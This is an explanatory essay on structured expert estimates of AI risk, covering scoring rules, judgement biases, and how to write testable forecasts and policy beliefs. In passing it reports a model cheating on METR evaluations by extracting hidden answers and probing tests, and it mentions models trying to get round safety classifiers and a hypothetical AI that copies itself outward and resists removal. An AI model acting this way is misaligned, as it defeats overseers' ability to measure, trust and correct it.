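# Structured expert estimates of AI risk, and checklists against biased judgement

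## What an expert risk estimate is and how it goes wrong

An expert risk estimate is a judgement, by someone who knows a field, of how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. People use such estimates when they have no adequate record of past harm. A motor insurer can look up what happened to a million drivers similar to a new customer, but companies that build frontier AI systems (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) have no comparable record for a new model. Their decision whether to release it depends partly on a judgement about, for example, whether it would help a small group make a biological weapon.

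The decision-maker has to rely on weaker evidence, such as test results, analogies with other technologies, and arguments about what an attacker would need. Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, a study for the research organisation RAND, sorted the inputs to a decision by how much evidence supports them. Knowledge has a great deal of evidence and speculation has little or none. Opinion is the broad area between them, where there is some basis for belief but also a fair chance of being wrong. Most estimates of AI risk are opinion in this sense, and some are closer to speculation. Dalkey thought that good procedures could improve opinion, but he found it hard to say how much a decision-maker gains from refined speculation.

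### Probability as a degree of belief

Risk means the likelihood of a harm together with its severity. One way to combine them is to multiply the severity of each possible harm by its probability and add up the results. By this measure, a one-in-ten chance of 100 deaths equals a one-in-10,000 chance of 100,000 deaths, because both come to ten expected deaths. Few governments would treat these risks alike, which is a good reason to keep likelihood and severity separate. A questionnaire can do this by fixing the severity in the question, such as an event that kills more than a stated number of people, and asking the expert only for the likelihood.

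That likelihood is a subjective probability, a degree of belief expressed as a number between 0 and 1. In betting terms, a person who gives an event a probability of 0.9 should be just willing to risk $9 to win $1 if it happens. A single outcome can rarely show that such a number is wrong. If an expert gives an event 5% and it happens, the expert may have misjudged it or been unlucky. Luck mostly cancels out over several hundred forecasts, so the record can provide evidence that the forecaster judges probabilities poorly.

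Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about one in five of the events they give a 20% chance will happen. Forecasts can easily be calibrated without being useful. Where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Forecasters also need discrimination, the ability to tell likely cases from unlikely ones. A forecaster who says 10% on half of the days and 50% on the other half, and whose numbers match the frequencies, is equally well calibrated but much more useful, because the forecasts show which days are more likely to be wet.

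Bias and noise describe how judgements miss. Bias is error in one direction; noise is scatter, either between judges or between one judge's answers on different occasions. Suppose that the right answer is 8% and three experts say 2%, 4% and 6%. Their average is 4%, so the panel has a bias of minus four points, and the spread around 4% is noise. The two add up exactly:

$$\text{mean squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

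Here that is 16 + 2.67 = 18.67. Averaging the experts' estimates removes the second term, the noise, but leaves the first, which comes from bias. Dalkey remarked that experts with apparently equal credentials are likely to give quite different answers to the same question. In his data, which came from questions with known answers, the error of the group's median fell as groups grew, up to the largest size he used, 29 people. For AI catastrophe, comparing the experts' answers reveals the noise but not the bias, because nobody knows the true probability, which is 8% in this example.

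### Scoring a forecaster

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the mean squared gap between forecasts and outcomes. With $p_i$ for the probability given to event $i$, and $o_i$ equal to 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not,

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. The logarithmic score looks only at the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually occurred. Written as a penalty, so that lower is again better, it is

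$$\text{Log} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[o_i \ln p_i + (1-o_i)\ln(1-p_i)\right]$$

Both are proper scoring rules, which means forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who believes $q$ and reports $p$ has an expected score of $q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$, which equals $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$. The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when $p = q$.

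The score also rewards both calibration and discrimination. In the rainy town, the forecaster who always says 30% scores 0.21 on average. The forecaster who separates the days into those with a 10% chance of rain and those with a 50% chance scores 0.17, and the improvement comes entirely from discrimination.

The two rules score confident mistakes differently. Suppose Marta and Piet forecast whether three events will happen in the month after a model's release: someone publishes a way around its safeguards, the company withdraws the model, and a regulator opens an inquiry. The first and third happen.

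| Event | Happened | Marta | Brier | Log | Piet | Brier | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Way round safeguards | yes | 95% | 0.0025 | 0.05 | 45% | 0.3025 | 0.80 |
| Withdrawal | no | 5% | 0.0025 | 0.05 | 60% | 0.3600 | 0.92 |
| Inquiry | yes | 1% | 0.9801 | 4.61 | 40% | 0.3600 | 0.92 |
| Mean | | | 0.328 | 1.57 | | 0.341 | 0.88 |

Marta wins on the Brier score and loses heavily on the logarithmic one. Piet leaned the wrong way every time, but never far. Marta was nearly right twice and then gave 1% to something that happened. Under the Brier score that miss can cost at most 1, so two good answers make up for it. The logarithmic penalty has no ceiling: had she said 0.1%, her Brier penalty for the inquiry would have crept up from 0.980 to 0.998 while the logarithmic one rose from 4.61 to 6.91, and a flat zero would have cost her an infinite penalty. (Someone who answered 50% three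 times would have beaten them both, at 0.25 and 0.69. Three events are far too few to judge anybody.)

Scores help least with probabilities near zero, which are what most serious AI risks call for. If one expert says 1% and another says 0.1% for events whose true chance is 1%, the second understates the risk tenfold, yet their expected Brier scores differ by only 0.000081 per forecast. By a rough calculation, it takes around two thousand independent events for that gap to reach two standard errors, or about a thousand with the logarithmic score. No one will ever have a thousand independent AI catastrophes to score, so a forecaster's record has to come from more ordinary questions, and whether skill carries over from those is also a matter of judgement.

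### The known errors

Psychologists have identified many ways in which probability judgements go wrong. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974), the source of much of this work, argued that people replace hard questions about probability with easier ones, and that these short cuts usually work well but sometimes produce large, predictable errors. People can make these errors without any motive to favour a particular answer, and several of the errors persisted when experimenters paid for correct answers. An expert whose employer wants to release the product being assessed may also have a motive to give a low estimate.

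Overconfidence is easiest to see when people state ranges. In studies that Tversky and Kahneman reviewed, subjects chose low and high values for a quantity, such as the Dow Jones average, so that they were 98% sure the true value lay between them. The true value fell outside the range about 30% of the time, instead of the 2% that their stated confidence implied. Sophisticated subjects made the same error, and proper scoring rules did not eliminate it.

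The form of the question matters a good deal. In one experiment, a group was asked about 24 quantities, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Peking, and gave values that they thought had a 10% or a 90% chance of exceeding the truth. Events to which this group had in effect given a 10% chance happened 24% of the time. A second group saw the first group's median values for the same quantities and judged the odds that each exceeded the truth. This group erred the other way, and events they put at 34% on average happened 26% of the time.

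Anchoring is the pull of a starting number on the final estimate. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects, then asked them whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number it showed, and what the percentage was. The median estimate was 25% in the group that saw 10 and 45% in the group that saw 65. An expert who hears a colleague's figure before giving one is in a similar position, except that the colleague's figure may be informative.

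Availability is the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. People who heard a list of well-known men and women wrongly judged that the sex with the more famous names was more numerous. Davies and Roy-Stang (2025), in *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts*, argue that availability could distort estimates of AI risk in either direction, because a run of frightening headlines would raise them and having no memory of an extinction would lower them. They offer this as a prediction and suggest experiments to test it.

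A base rate is how often events of a given kind have happened in the past, and people give it too little weight once they have a story about the particular case. Tversky and Kahneman told some subjects that a set of personality sketches came from 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and told others that it came from 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a given sketch described an engineer should have been 5.44 times higher in the first group, but the two groups gave essentially the same answers. Both groups answered 50% even for a man named Dick, whose sketch was written to give no information about his profession. Davies and Roy-Stang note that later reviews found people more often underweight base rates than ignore them. For a new technology, it is also hard to decide which past events are of the same kind.

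The conjunction error is rating two things together as more probable than one of them alone. It breaks the rule that $P(A \text{ and } B)$ cannot exceed $P(A)$, which *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) calls perhaps the simplest in probability. Tversky and Kahneman's best-known example describes Linda, a bright, outspoken woman who cared about social justice as a student, and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. According to Futility Closet's *The Linda Problem* (2011), 85% of respondents chose the second.

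The error is much rarer when the question asks for frequencies, and critics reply that people may hear "bank teller" as "bank teller and not a feminist". That kind of misreading can't explain another of the experiments. One group of policy experts judged the probability that the United States would suspend relations with the Soviet Union, and another group judged the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the United States would then suspend relations. The second group gave the higher probability. The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that each group saw only one statement, so nobody could have read the first as "suspension but no invasion".

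Experts who imagine detailed disasters can still understate the total danger. Tversky and Kahneman describe a study by Maya Bar-Hillel in which most people preferred to bet on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red (a chance of 0.48) rather than once from a bag that was half red (0.50). They also preferred the single draw to betting on at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag that was 10% red (0.52). People overestimate the chance that every event in a series will happen, and underestimate the chance that at least one of many events will. A single story of how an AI model leads to disaster requires every step to happen, while the total risk is the chance that at least one such story comes true. The same panel might therefore overestimate the risk from one scenario and underestimate the total.

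Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that fits what one already believes. In Peter Wason's 1960 experiment, subjects were told that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule, and they tried to discover it by proposing other triples. Many guessed something like "rising by two", tested only triples that fitted the guess, and confidently announced the wrong rule. The actual rule was any three numbers in increasing order, so testing a triple such as 1, 2, 7 would have exposed the mistake.

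Groups add their own errors, and deference to status is the most awkward of these for a panel of experts. In Paul Torrance's 1954 study of bomber crews, crews were more likely to adopt a correct answer when it came from the pilot than when it came from the gunner. Dalkey wrote that the person who talks most in a discussion sways the group, although how much someone talks has very little to do with how much they know, and that group pressure distorts individual judgement, as Solomon Asch's experiments had shown. He reported that at RAND and elsewhere, face-to-face discussion more often than not produced a less accurate answer than the median of the members' earlier individual answers.

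### Where structured methods came from

Structured elicitation, which means obtaining experts' judgements by a fixed and documented procedure, began largely as a response to that last problem. At RAND in 1953, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer had experts answer questionnaires in rounds, with controlled feedback in between. They described the result in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963). Sackman (1974), also at RAND, judged conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated in *Delphi Assessment*. The next impetus came from nuclear safety, where the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975, led by Norman Rasmussen, documented its use of expert judgement step by step. This showed how widely the experts differed and raised the question of whom to believe, which Roger Cooke later answered by scoring experts on questions whose answers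 the analyst already knew. In the 2010s the research agency of the US intelligence services ran forecasting tournaments in which thousands of volunteers assigned probabilities to world events. Most of the questions closed within about a year, so the organisers could score every forecaster and identify those who were consistently good.

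## Stating forecasts and policy beliefs so that events can prove them wrong

The tournament organisers could score their volunteers only because each question had an answer that nobody could seriously dispute afterwards. Few statements about AI risk can be scored this way. If someone predicts that "AI will cause a serious cyberattack next year", people may disagree when the year is over about whether an incident was serious, or whether AI caused it or only helped the criminals who did.

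### The clarity test

Decision analysts check whether a question is clear by imagining a clairvoyant who knows every future fact but can't read minds. The question passes this clarity test if she could answer it without asking what it means. The test owes much to Ronald Howard, a founder of decision analysis at Stanford University. The cyberattack sentence fails because the clairvoyant would have to ask whether a model "causes" an attack when a criminal uses it to polish an email, how much damage is serious, and whether an attack counts if it starts in December and is discovered in March.

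This version passes, or nearly:

> In 2027, a cyberattack will force a hospital in the United States to turn away emergency patients for at least 24 hours, and by 30 June 2028 the hospital or a federal agency will have stated publicly that the attackers used an AI model to find or exploit the weakness. If their statements conflict, an arbitrator named today decides. The probability that both happen is 15%.

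This forecast specifies an event, a threshold (24 hours), two dates (one for the attack and one for the evidence), a source, a judge and a probability. A forecast that lacks any of these leaves room for argument later. Question writers often forget the date for the evidence.

A precisely defined forecast can leave out important events. The hospital forecast excludes a far worse attack on a power grid, and any attack whose investigators never mention AI. The 15% applies only to the narrow event, so quoting it as the chance of "a serious AI cyberattack" misstates the forecast. Setting the threshold on total harm is one way to include more events. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) recommend claims of the form "an X% probability of more than $Y in annual cyber damages". They point out that a prediction of "significantly" more damage is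 very hard to falsify, whereas someone who predicts a tenfold rise and then sees no change in the yearly figures knows that the model behind the prediction needs re-examining.

### Words for probability

The sixth part, the probability, is the one organisations most often replace with a word. In March 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped produce the estimate, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a State Department official later asked him what the phrase meant. Kent said odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, because he and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had agreed on the wording, and their figures ranged from 20% to 80%.

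He proposed a fixed vocabulary in which "probable" meant 75%, give or take about 12 points, and "almost certainly not" meant 7%, give or take about 5. Some colleagues, whom he called the poets, thought the numbers made judgements seem more exact than they were. Official bodies have since adopted similar scales, but they define some of the same terms differently. "Very unlikely" means a chance of at most 10% in the UN climate panel's reports, and 5 to 20% in the standard that American intelligence agencies have used since 2015.

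Readers also disagree about what such phrases mean. For a 2018 article in *Harvard Business Review*, Andrew and Michael Mauboussin asked about 1,700 people to put numbers on common phrases. Most answers for "real possibility" fell between 20% and 80%, the same spread that Kent had found among the people who wrote a single document. In a 2014 study, David Budescu and colleagues gave sentences from the climate panel's reports to people in 24 countries. Readers took "very likely" to mean a lower probability than the scientists intended, and "very unlikely" to mean a higher one.

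Publishing a glossary doesn't fix this. Bonnie Wintle and colleagues, in *Verbal Probabilities* (2019), tested the US intelligence community's scale of probability words on 924 people. Without guidance, the numbers readers gave for the words matched the official meanings 32% of the time. Letting readers open a table in a new window or see a note on mouse-over made little difference. Printing the range in brackets after the word raised agreement to 66%, but about a third of readings still fell outside the printed range.

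Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues tested the objection that numerical forecasts are falsely precise in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018). They took 888,328 numerical forecasts of world events and rounded them to the coarse categories that the usual words for probability imply. Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate, so the extra precision was informative. However, the events were mostly near-term and political, and the result doesn't show that anyone can tell a 0.1% risk of catastrophe from a 0.3% one.

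### "Very low", "low" and "cannot rule out"

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rates the risk of serious harm from misaligned models, meaning models that act on aims their makers did not intend. In February 2026 it called the overall risk from Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the safety document published with the model in July, put the risk at "very low, but higher than" for models before Claude Mythos Preview. On 1 September the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the rating to "low rather than very low", and three weeks later the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept it at "low".

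These ratings give some information about whether the risk rose or fell, but not by how much. The company had already kept the rating at "very low" through a rise in risk before it changed the word. The words are also easy to mix up. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected its card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because the summary put the alignment risk at "low" and the body put it at "very low". While both words were in the document, no event could have shown a reader which one was wrong.

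Anthropic attributed the September change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Numbers would make that reasoning easy to follow, because a probability already has the uncertainty inside it. Suppose that an assessor thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 0.1%. Her overall probability is the average, 0.055%. If the incidents then persuade her to give a 20% chance to the risk being 1%, and to split the rest evenly as before, the average becomes

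$$0.4 \times 0.01\% + 0.4 \times 0.1\% + 0.2 \times 1\% = 0.244\%$$

Her overall figure has more than quadrupled, although she still thinks one of the two lower figures is probably right.

To make the rating testable, Anthropic would first have to define the event precisely. The Opus 5 card describes it only as "significantly harmful" and "substantially enabled" by a model's misaligned actions. A testable version might give a 0.2% probability that, by the end of 2027, a Claude model will take an action that no user or employee requested and that contributes to at least ten deaths or $1 billion of losses. A court, a government inquiry or a panel named in advance would judge whether this had happened. A year without such an event would be almost as likely if the true probability were 2% as if it were 0.2%, so the company would also need to forecast more common events. It reported that monitoring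 of Opus 5 caught attempts to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions, or to gain illegitimate access to a service, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. Anthropic could forecast that rate for its next model and check the forecast within months.

Outsiders can test a claim against a numerical threshold only if they can see the measurements. One sign Anthropic looks for when deciding whether AI has dramatically sped up the company's research is a sustained doubling, caused by AI, in the pace of progress. That is much more precise than "very low". But Anthropic publishes only a limited part of its internal measures, for competitive reasons, so an outside judge would have to take the company's word on whether the doubling had happened.

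Stating probabilities in words also makes it hard to check how an argument fits together. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) calls it "very unlikely" that severe and pervasive misalignment has escaped notice, and supports this with four claims, two worded "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely". The four claims could well justify the stronger wording if their evidence is independent, but not if they draw on the same few tests. To judge this, a reader needs a numerical probability for each claim and an account of how much the evidence overlaps.

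*Where Would Good Forecasts Most Help AI Governance Efforts?* describes an attempt to write forecasting questions about whether AI companies would keep their safety promises. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy promised security that would make hackers without state backing "unlikely" to steal its models, but the essay found no definition of "unlikely" in the policy and no indication of whose opinion counted. It therefore read the promise as leniently as possible. Anthropic would break it only if credible reports showed that its leaders thought theft "not unlikely" and then made no attempt to improve security. That question can be resolved, but a company with poor security would pass if its leaders believed theft was unlikely.

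Reuters reported in August 2026, in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, that OpenAI "cannot rule out" that its new model would reach the "critical" level of its safety framework. The phrase makes sense as a reason for caution, because the company treats a model as dangerous until tests show otherwise. But it is empty as a forecast, because it fits any probability above zero and would have been true whether or not Astra turned out to be critical. OpenAI placed the model at that level on 1 September, as it recounts in *Path to Astra*. If it had given a probability in August, this result would have counted against a forecast of 10% and in favour of a forecast of 80%.

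Even then, OpenAI would have been grading its own forecast, and a company may choose the higher level as a precaution without having seen the capability. The level would need a test that others could apply. For biological and similar weapons, *Where Would Good Forecasts Most Help AI Governance Efforts?* suggests comparing two matched experts, only one of whom has the model. The level is reached if the expert with the model develops a new threat that a panel judges as harmful as the worst known class of agents, and the other fails to do so in the same time. This definition is far clearer than the original, but nobody ought to run that trial to its end. A forecast would have to use a safer substitute, and people would argue about which substitute to accept.

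### How a careful criterion fails

Numerical benchmarks seem to avoid these problems. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, publishes a "50% time horizon" for each model. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), this is the time a human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Suppose that in April 2026 a forecaster gave a 70% probability to the claim that "by 30 June 2026 METR will publish a 50% time horizon of at least 24 hours for an OpenAI model." This claim has an event, a threshold, a date and a respected source.

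On 26 June METR (2026) published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer, and in others it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would run on its work. The model's estimated time horizon depends on how the cheating attempts are treated.

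| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon (95% interval) | At least 24 hours? | Brier score of the 70% forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) | no | 0.49 |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) | yes | 0.09 |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | yes | 0.09 |

METR's standard rule counts cheating as failure, so a question containing the words "by METR's standard method" would have resolved as no. However, METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement, and it believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks also affect how often a model cheats. A judge could reasonably cancel the question for that reason. A question that relies on one organisation's publications also needs a rule for the case where nothing appears. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, and although METR made no change to its conclusions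 as a result, it notes that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that rested on confidential information.

The second example is ambiguous because it doesn't specify the software used to run the model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games from the ARC Prize foundation. A model has to work out the rules by playing. Suppose a forecaster wrote, "By 31 December 2026 a model will score at least 90% on the semi-private games of ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize." In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for OpenAI's new model, each using a different harness, which is the program that shows the model each game and passes on its moves. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which falls short of the forecast, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which meets it. Naming ARC Prize's public *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* as the source wouldn't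 have helped, because it lists results from both harnesses.

The harnesses differ in what they keep from one request to the next. The Standard harness keeps the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning, and it condenses long conversations. Changing the harness has a larger effect than raising the reasoning effort. Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter even with reasoning effort set to "none". Reasoning effort also matters within the Standard harness. A forecast with a 50% threshold would have come true at maximum effort but failed at medium, where Astra scored 38.6%.

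A careful question writer had some warning that the harness could affect scores. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games once the company stopped the harness from discarding the model's reasoning after every move and from dropping its oldest messages. OpenAI had an obvious interest in the higher score, but the explanation is specific and the later results for Astra fit it. A judge who relied on the press might have missed the harness's effect. OpenAI gave 99.9% in its launch announcement without naming the harness in that sentence, and many outlets then compared the figure with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it made the same comparison.

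The two scores measure different things, and neither is the true score. ARC Prize regards the Standard harness as the fair comparison between companies, and the other as a measure of how well a model does with the features its own developer built for it. A forecaster has to decide which of these matters. It also helps to specify the version of the test, the settings, whether the best score counts, and what happens if the source changes its method. But nobody in the spring could have listed everything that might go wrong by September. A sentence about the question's purpose, such as "this is about how models compare under equal conditions", would help the judge decide cases that the detailed terms don't cover.

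### From a policy belief to a forecast

Beliefs about policy are harder to test because they usually contain several claims. An Illinois law requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. Someone might say, "Illinois was right, because audits will make these companies safer and the companies will comply." That statement contains a value judgement, a causal claim and a factual forecast.

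The belief that a somewhat lower risk is worth the money and delay that audits cost is a value judgement, so events can't refute it. Two people could agree on every consequence of the law and still disagree about whether the law was good. The belief that the companies will comply is a factual forecast, and making it testable takes only the usual steps of setting a date and defining the terms. One could write that by 31 December 2028 every developer the law covers will have completed an audit by an independent firm. The definition of "independent" could come from *Where Would Good Forecasts Most Help AI Governance Efforts?*, which would exclude auditors who hold shares in the company or whose key staff have family ties or friendships of more than a year with its management.

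The causal claim, that audits will make the companies safer, compares what would happen with the law to what would happen without it. Howard's clairvoyant is less useful here because she knows everything that will happen but not what would have happened otherwise. The usual substitute is a pair of conditional forecasts that give the probability of the same outcome, one assuming the law passes and the other assuming it doesn't.

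They need a measure first. The number of incidents that companies report is a poor one, because audits may bring more incidents to light and make an effective law look harmful. Suppose instead that in December 2029 an outside laboratory buys ordinary access to the main model of every developer that the law covers, and of the ten largest developers that fall below its size limit. Testers spend one day on each model trying to make it fulfil 200 forbidden requests from a sealed list. The share it fulfils is its breach rate. The pair could then read:

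- If the audit duty applies without a break from 1 January 2028 to 31 December 2029, the median breach rate of the covered developers will be at least ten points below that of the smaller ones. Probability: 50%.
- If Congress, a court or the Illinois legislature cancels or suspends the duty for any part of that period, the median breach rate of the covered developers will be at least ten points below that of the smaller ones. Probability: 35%.

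Only one of the two forecasts will ever resolve, and the other will lapse. Events therefore can't check the 15-point difference directly, but a forecaster who writes many such pairs will build up a record on the forecasts that do resolve.

Even if both numbers are perfectly calibrated, the difference between them may not be the effect of the law, because whatever keeps the law in force may also affect safety. Laws tend to pass, and to survive, where people already see danger. The following numbers are invented and are for a simpler outcome, a serious incident in 2028 or 2029.

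| | If 2027 is alarming | If 2027 is calm |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of such a year | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that the law stays in force | 90% | 50% |
| Chance of a serious incident with the law | 30% | 7.5% |
| Chance of a serious incident without it | 40% | 10% |

In both columns the law cuts the risk by a quarter. Yet the correct conditional forecasts are

$$P(\text{incident} \mid \text{law}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.30 + 0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.075}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.5} \approx 22\%$$

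$$P(\text{incident} \mid \text{no law}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.1 \times 0.40 + 0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.10}{0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.5} = 15\%$$

If someone could impose or remove the law regardless of what happened in 2027, the risk would be 18.75% with it and 25% without it. A careless reader of the forecasts above could conclude instead that audits add seven points of risk. The bias can also run the other way, for instance if the law survives only because the companies are already careful and see no reason to fight it.

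Forecasters can reduce the problem by making the suppositions more detailed, with separate pairs for an alarming 2027 and a calm one. This recovers the true effect exactly in the example, but in practice it works only for the common causes that somebody has thought of.

Randomisation also deals with the others, because the result of a lottery doesn't depend on how dangerous a company is. Esther Duflo and colleagues used it to study pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Factories chose and paid their own auditors, who routinely reported emissions just under the legal limit when the real figures were higher. The researchers randomly selected half of 473 plants to have auditors who were assigned by lot, paid from a common fund and subject to spot checks. Those auditors were 80% less likely to pass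 a plant falsely, and the plants went on to pollute less. This is some evidence that how auditors are chosen and paid matters a great deal, though factory emissions are far easier to measure than the safety of an AI model.

Randomising between AI companies is difficult because there are so few of them. If a regulator drew lots to audit four of eight developers in the first year, all four audited companies would do better than the other four by chance alone in one of the 70 possible draws. Anything less clear-cut would prove little, and serious incidents are too rare to show up at all. Randomising within companies would be more practical. For example, auditors could draw lots to decide which of a company's safeguards to examine first, then check whether those improve sooner than the rest.

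Where random assignment is impossible, a matched comparison is the next best option. If the breach rate fell from 30% before the law to 18% after it among covered developers, and from 35% to 30% among similar companies just under the size limit, subtracting the second fall from the first would give an estimated effect of 7 percentage points. This assumes that both rates would have changed by the same amount without the law. However, the largest companies might have improved faster anyway because they attract the most criticism. The smaller ones might also copy what the auditors recommend, which would hide part of the law's benefit.

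### Rigour against relevance

A sceptic could accept all of this and still object that the questions with clear answers aren't the ones that matter. Someone could be right about every hospital, breach rate and benchmark score and still know little more about whether AI will one day kill a great many people. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who helped to run the earlier tournaments, has faced this objection for years. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) mention the charge that those tournaments were "games of trivial pursuits" and accept much of the reasoning behind it. They write that the questions most relevant to policy may take decades to resolve, and that by then it may be too late to act.

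They propose a portfolio of questions, some easy to settle but of doubtful relevance and others plainly relevant but hard to settle. For the easily settled questions, they want clusters of early-warning signs. In 2015, experts nominated three such signs for a scenario in which AI badly disrupts office work by about 2040. The experts chose signs closely related to the outcome but not to one another, because three signs that always moved together would be little more useful than one.

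For questions about the distant future, Karger and colleagues propose reciprocal scoring. Organisers randomly divide highly accurate forecasters into teams, and each team predicts the other's median forecast. The teams get their scores within days, even on a question about 2050. In theory, if the teams can't collude, their best strategy is to work out what a thoughtful forecaster would conclude, which means thinking about the question itself. But the score measures agreement, so teams that share a bias will score well even when both are wrong. Karger and colleagues advise treating such scores warily, as imperfect proxies.

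ARC-AGI-3 shows that a rigorous test can prove a specific belief about AI wrong without settling the larger argument about general intelligence. Before the launch, ARC Prize expected that models might need many more moves than people, even when they solved a game. Within months, Astra, using the Provider Adapter harness, took fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of the levels, and ARC Prize reported that it had not expected this. ARC Prize had said from the start that a perfect score would not prove that a model had human-like general intelligence, and it doesn't claim that Astra has it, since the games are closed worlds with fixed rules.

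The policy questions in *Where Would Good Forecasts Most Help AI Governance Efforts?* fall somewhere in the middle of the portfolio. One is whether, by the end of 2028, US law will require outside tests of certain AI models and forbid the release of a model that reaches a set danger level until it passes further checks. Another is whether, if so, the law will also require tests for deliberate deception by the model. Both bear directly on what governments do, and both could be settled by reading the law. The definitions are still longer than the questions, and the two don't always agree. For example, a question about broken promises closes at the end of 2027, but its footnote covers promises made up to the end of 2028. The essay also expresses doubt that the skill of superforecasters, the people with the best records in past tournaments, carries over to the AI questions that matter most for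 action.

People can use the portfolio to find out quickly which of their smaller beliefs are wrong, but a resolved question bears on the large risk only if they have said beforehand how much each possible answer would change their estimate of that risk. Otherwise, someone who expects disaster and someone who doesn't can both look at Astra's score and become more confident.

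## Near-term questions that bear on long-run risk

A company deciding this year whether to release a model can't check which experts judge long-run AI risk well, because forecasts about 2100 can't be scored until most of those experts have retired or died. Researchers have tried to get around this delay by looking for near-term questions that bear on long-run risk, by having people who disagree look for such questions together, and by scoring forecasters against each other instead of against events.

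### Cruxes and conditional trees

A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's estimate of a larger question. Suppose Ana puts the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. She gives a 25% chance to a warning event before 2030, say an AI system that copies itself to outside servers and resists removal, and she would raise her estimate to 35% if it happened. Those three numbers fix a fourth, because her present estimate has to be the average of the two estimates she might hold in 2030, weighted by how likely she thinks each is:

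$$p = q\,p_1 + (1-q)\,p_0$$

Here $p$ is her current estimate, $q$ is the chance of the event, and $p_1$ and $p_0$ are her estimates if it does and doesn't happen. With her numbers, $0.20 = 0.25 \times 0.35 + 0.75 \times p_0$, so $p_0$ is 15%. If no warning event happens by 2030, Ana has to lower her estimate by five percentage points. People can easily forget that the absence of an alarming event should also change their estimate. If Ana insists that she would stay at 20% without the event, at least one of her other numbers is wrong.

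The rule also limits people who think the risk is tiny. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can put at most a 10% chance on their estimate being 1% or higher in 2030, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%.

A simple way to value a crux is by how far it can be expected to move the estimate. Ana's estimate has a 25% chance of moving 15 points and a 75% chance of moving 5, which averages 7.5 points. Suppose she instead asked whether an AI system will seize a national power grid. That would raise her estimate from 20% to 80%, but she thinks it has only a 1% chance of happening, and if it doesn't happen, her estimate will fall only to 19.4%. The expected movement is 1.2 points, about a sixth as much. The grid event is still worth planning for, but asking about it is unlikely to teach her much by 2030.

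Counting in points treats a move from 0.1% to 0.2% like a move from 15% to 15.1%, although the first doubles the risk. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, therefore use a logarithmic measure, which they call the value of information:

$$\text{VOI} = q\,D(p_1, p) + (1-q)\,D(p_0, p), \qquad D(a,b) = a\log\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\log\frac{1-a}{1-b}$$

The logarithmic measure is the improvement Ana expects in her logarithmic score from learning the answer to a question, divided by the most she could gain from any question. That maximum is what she would gain from learning whether the catastrophe happens. Her warning event scores 4.3% of the maximum and the power grid 1.7%. The logarithmic measure gives more weight to rare, shocking events, but the order stays the same.

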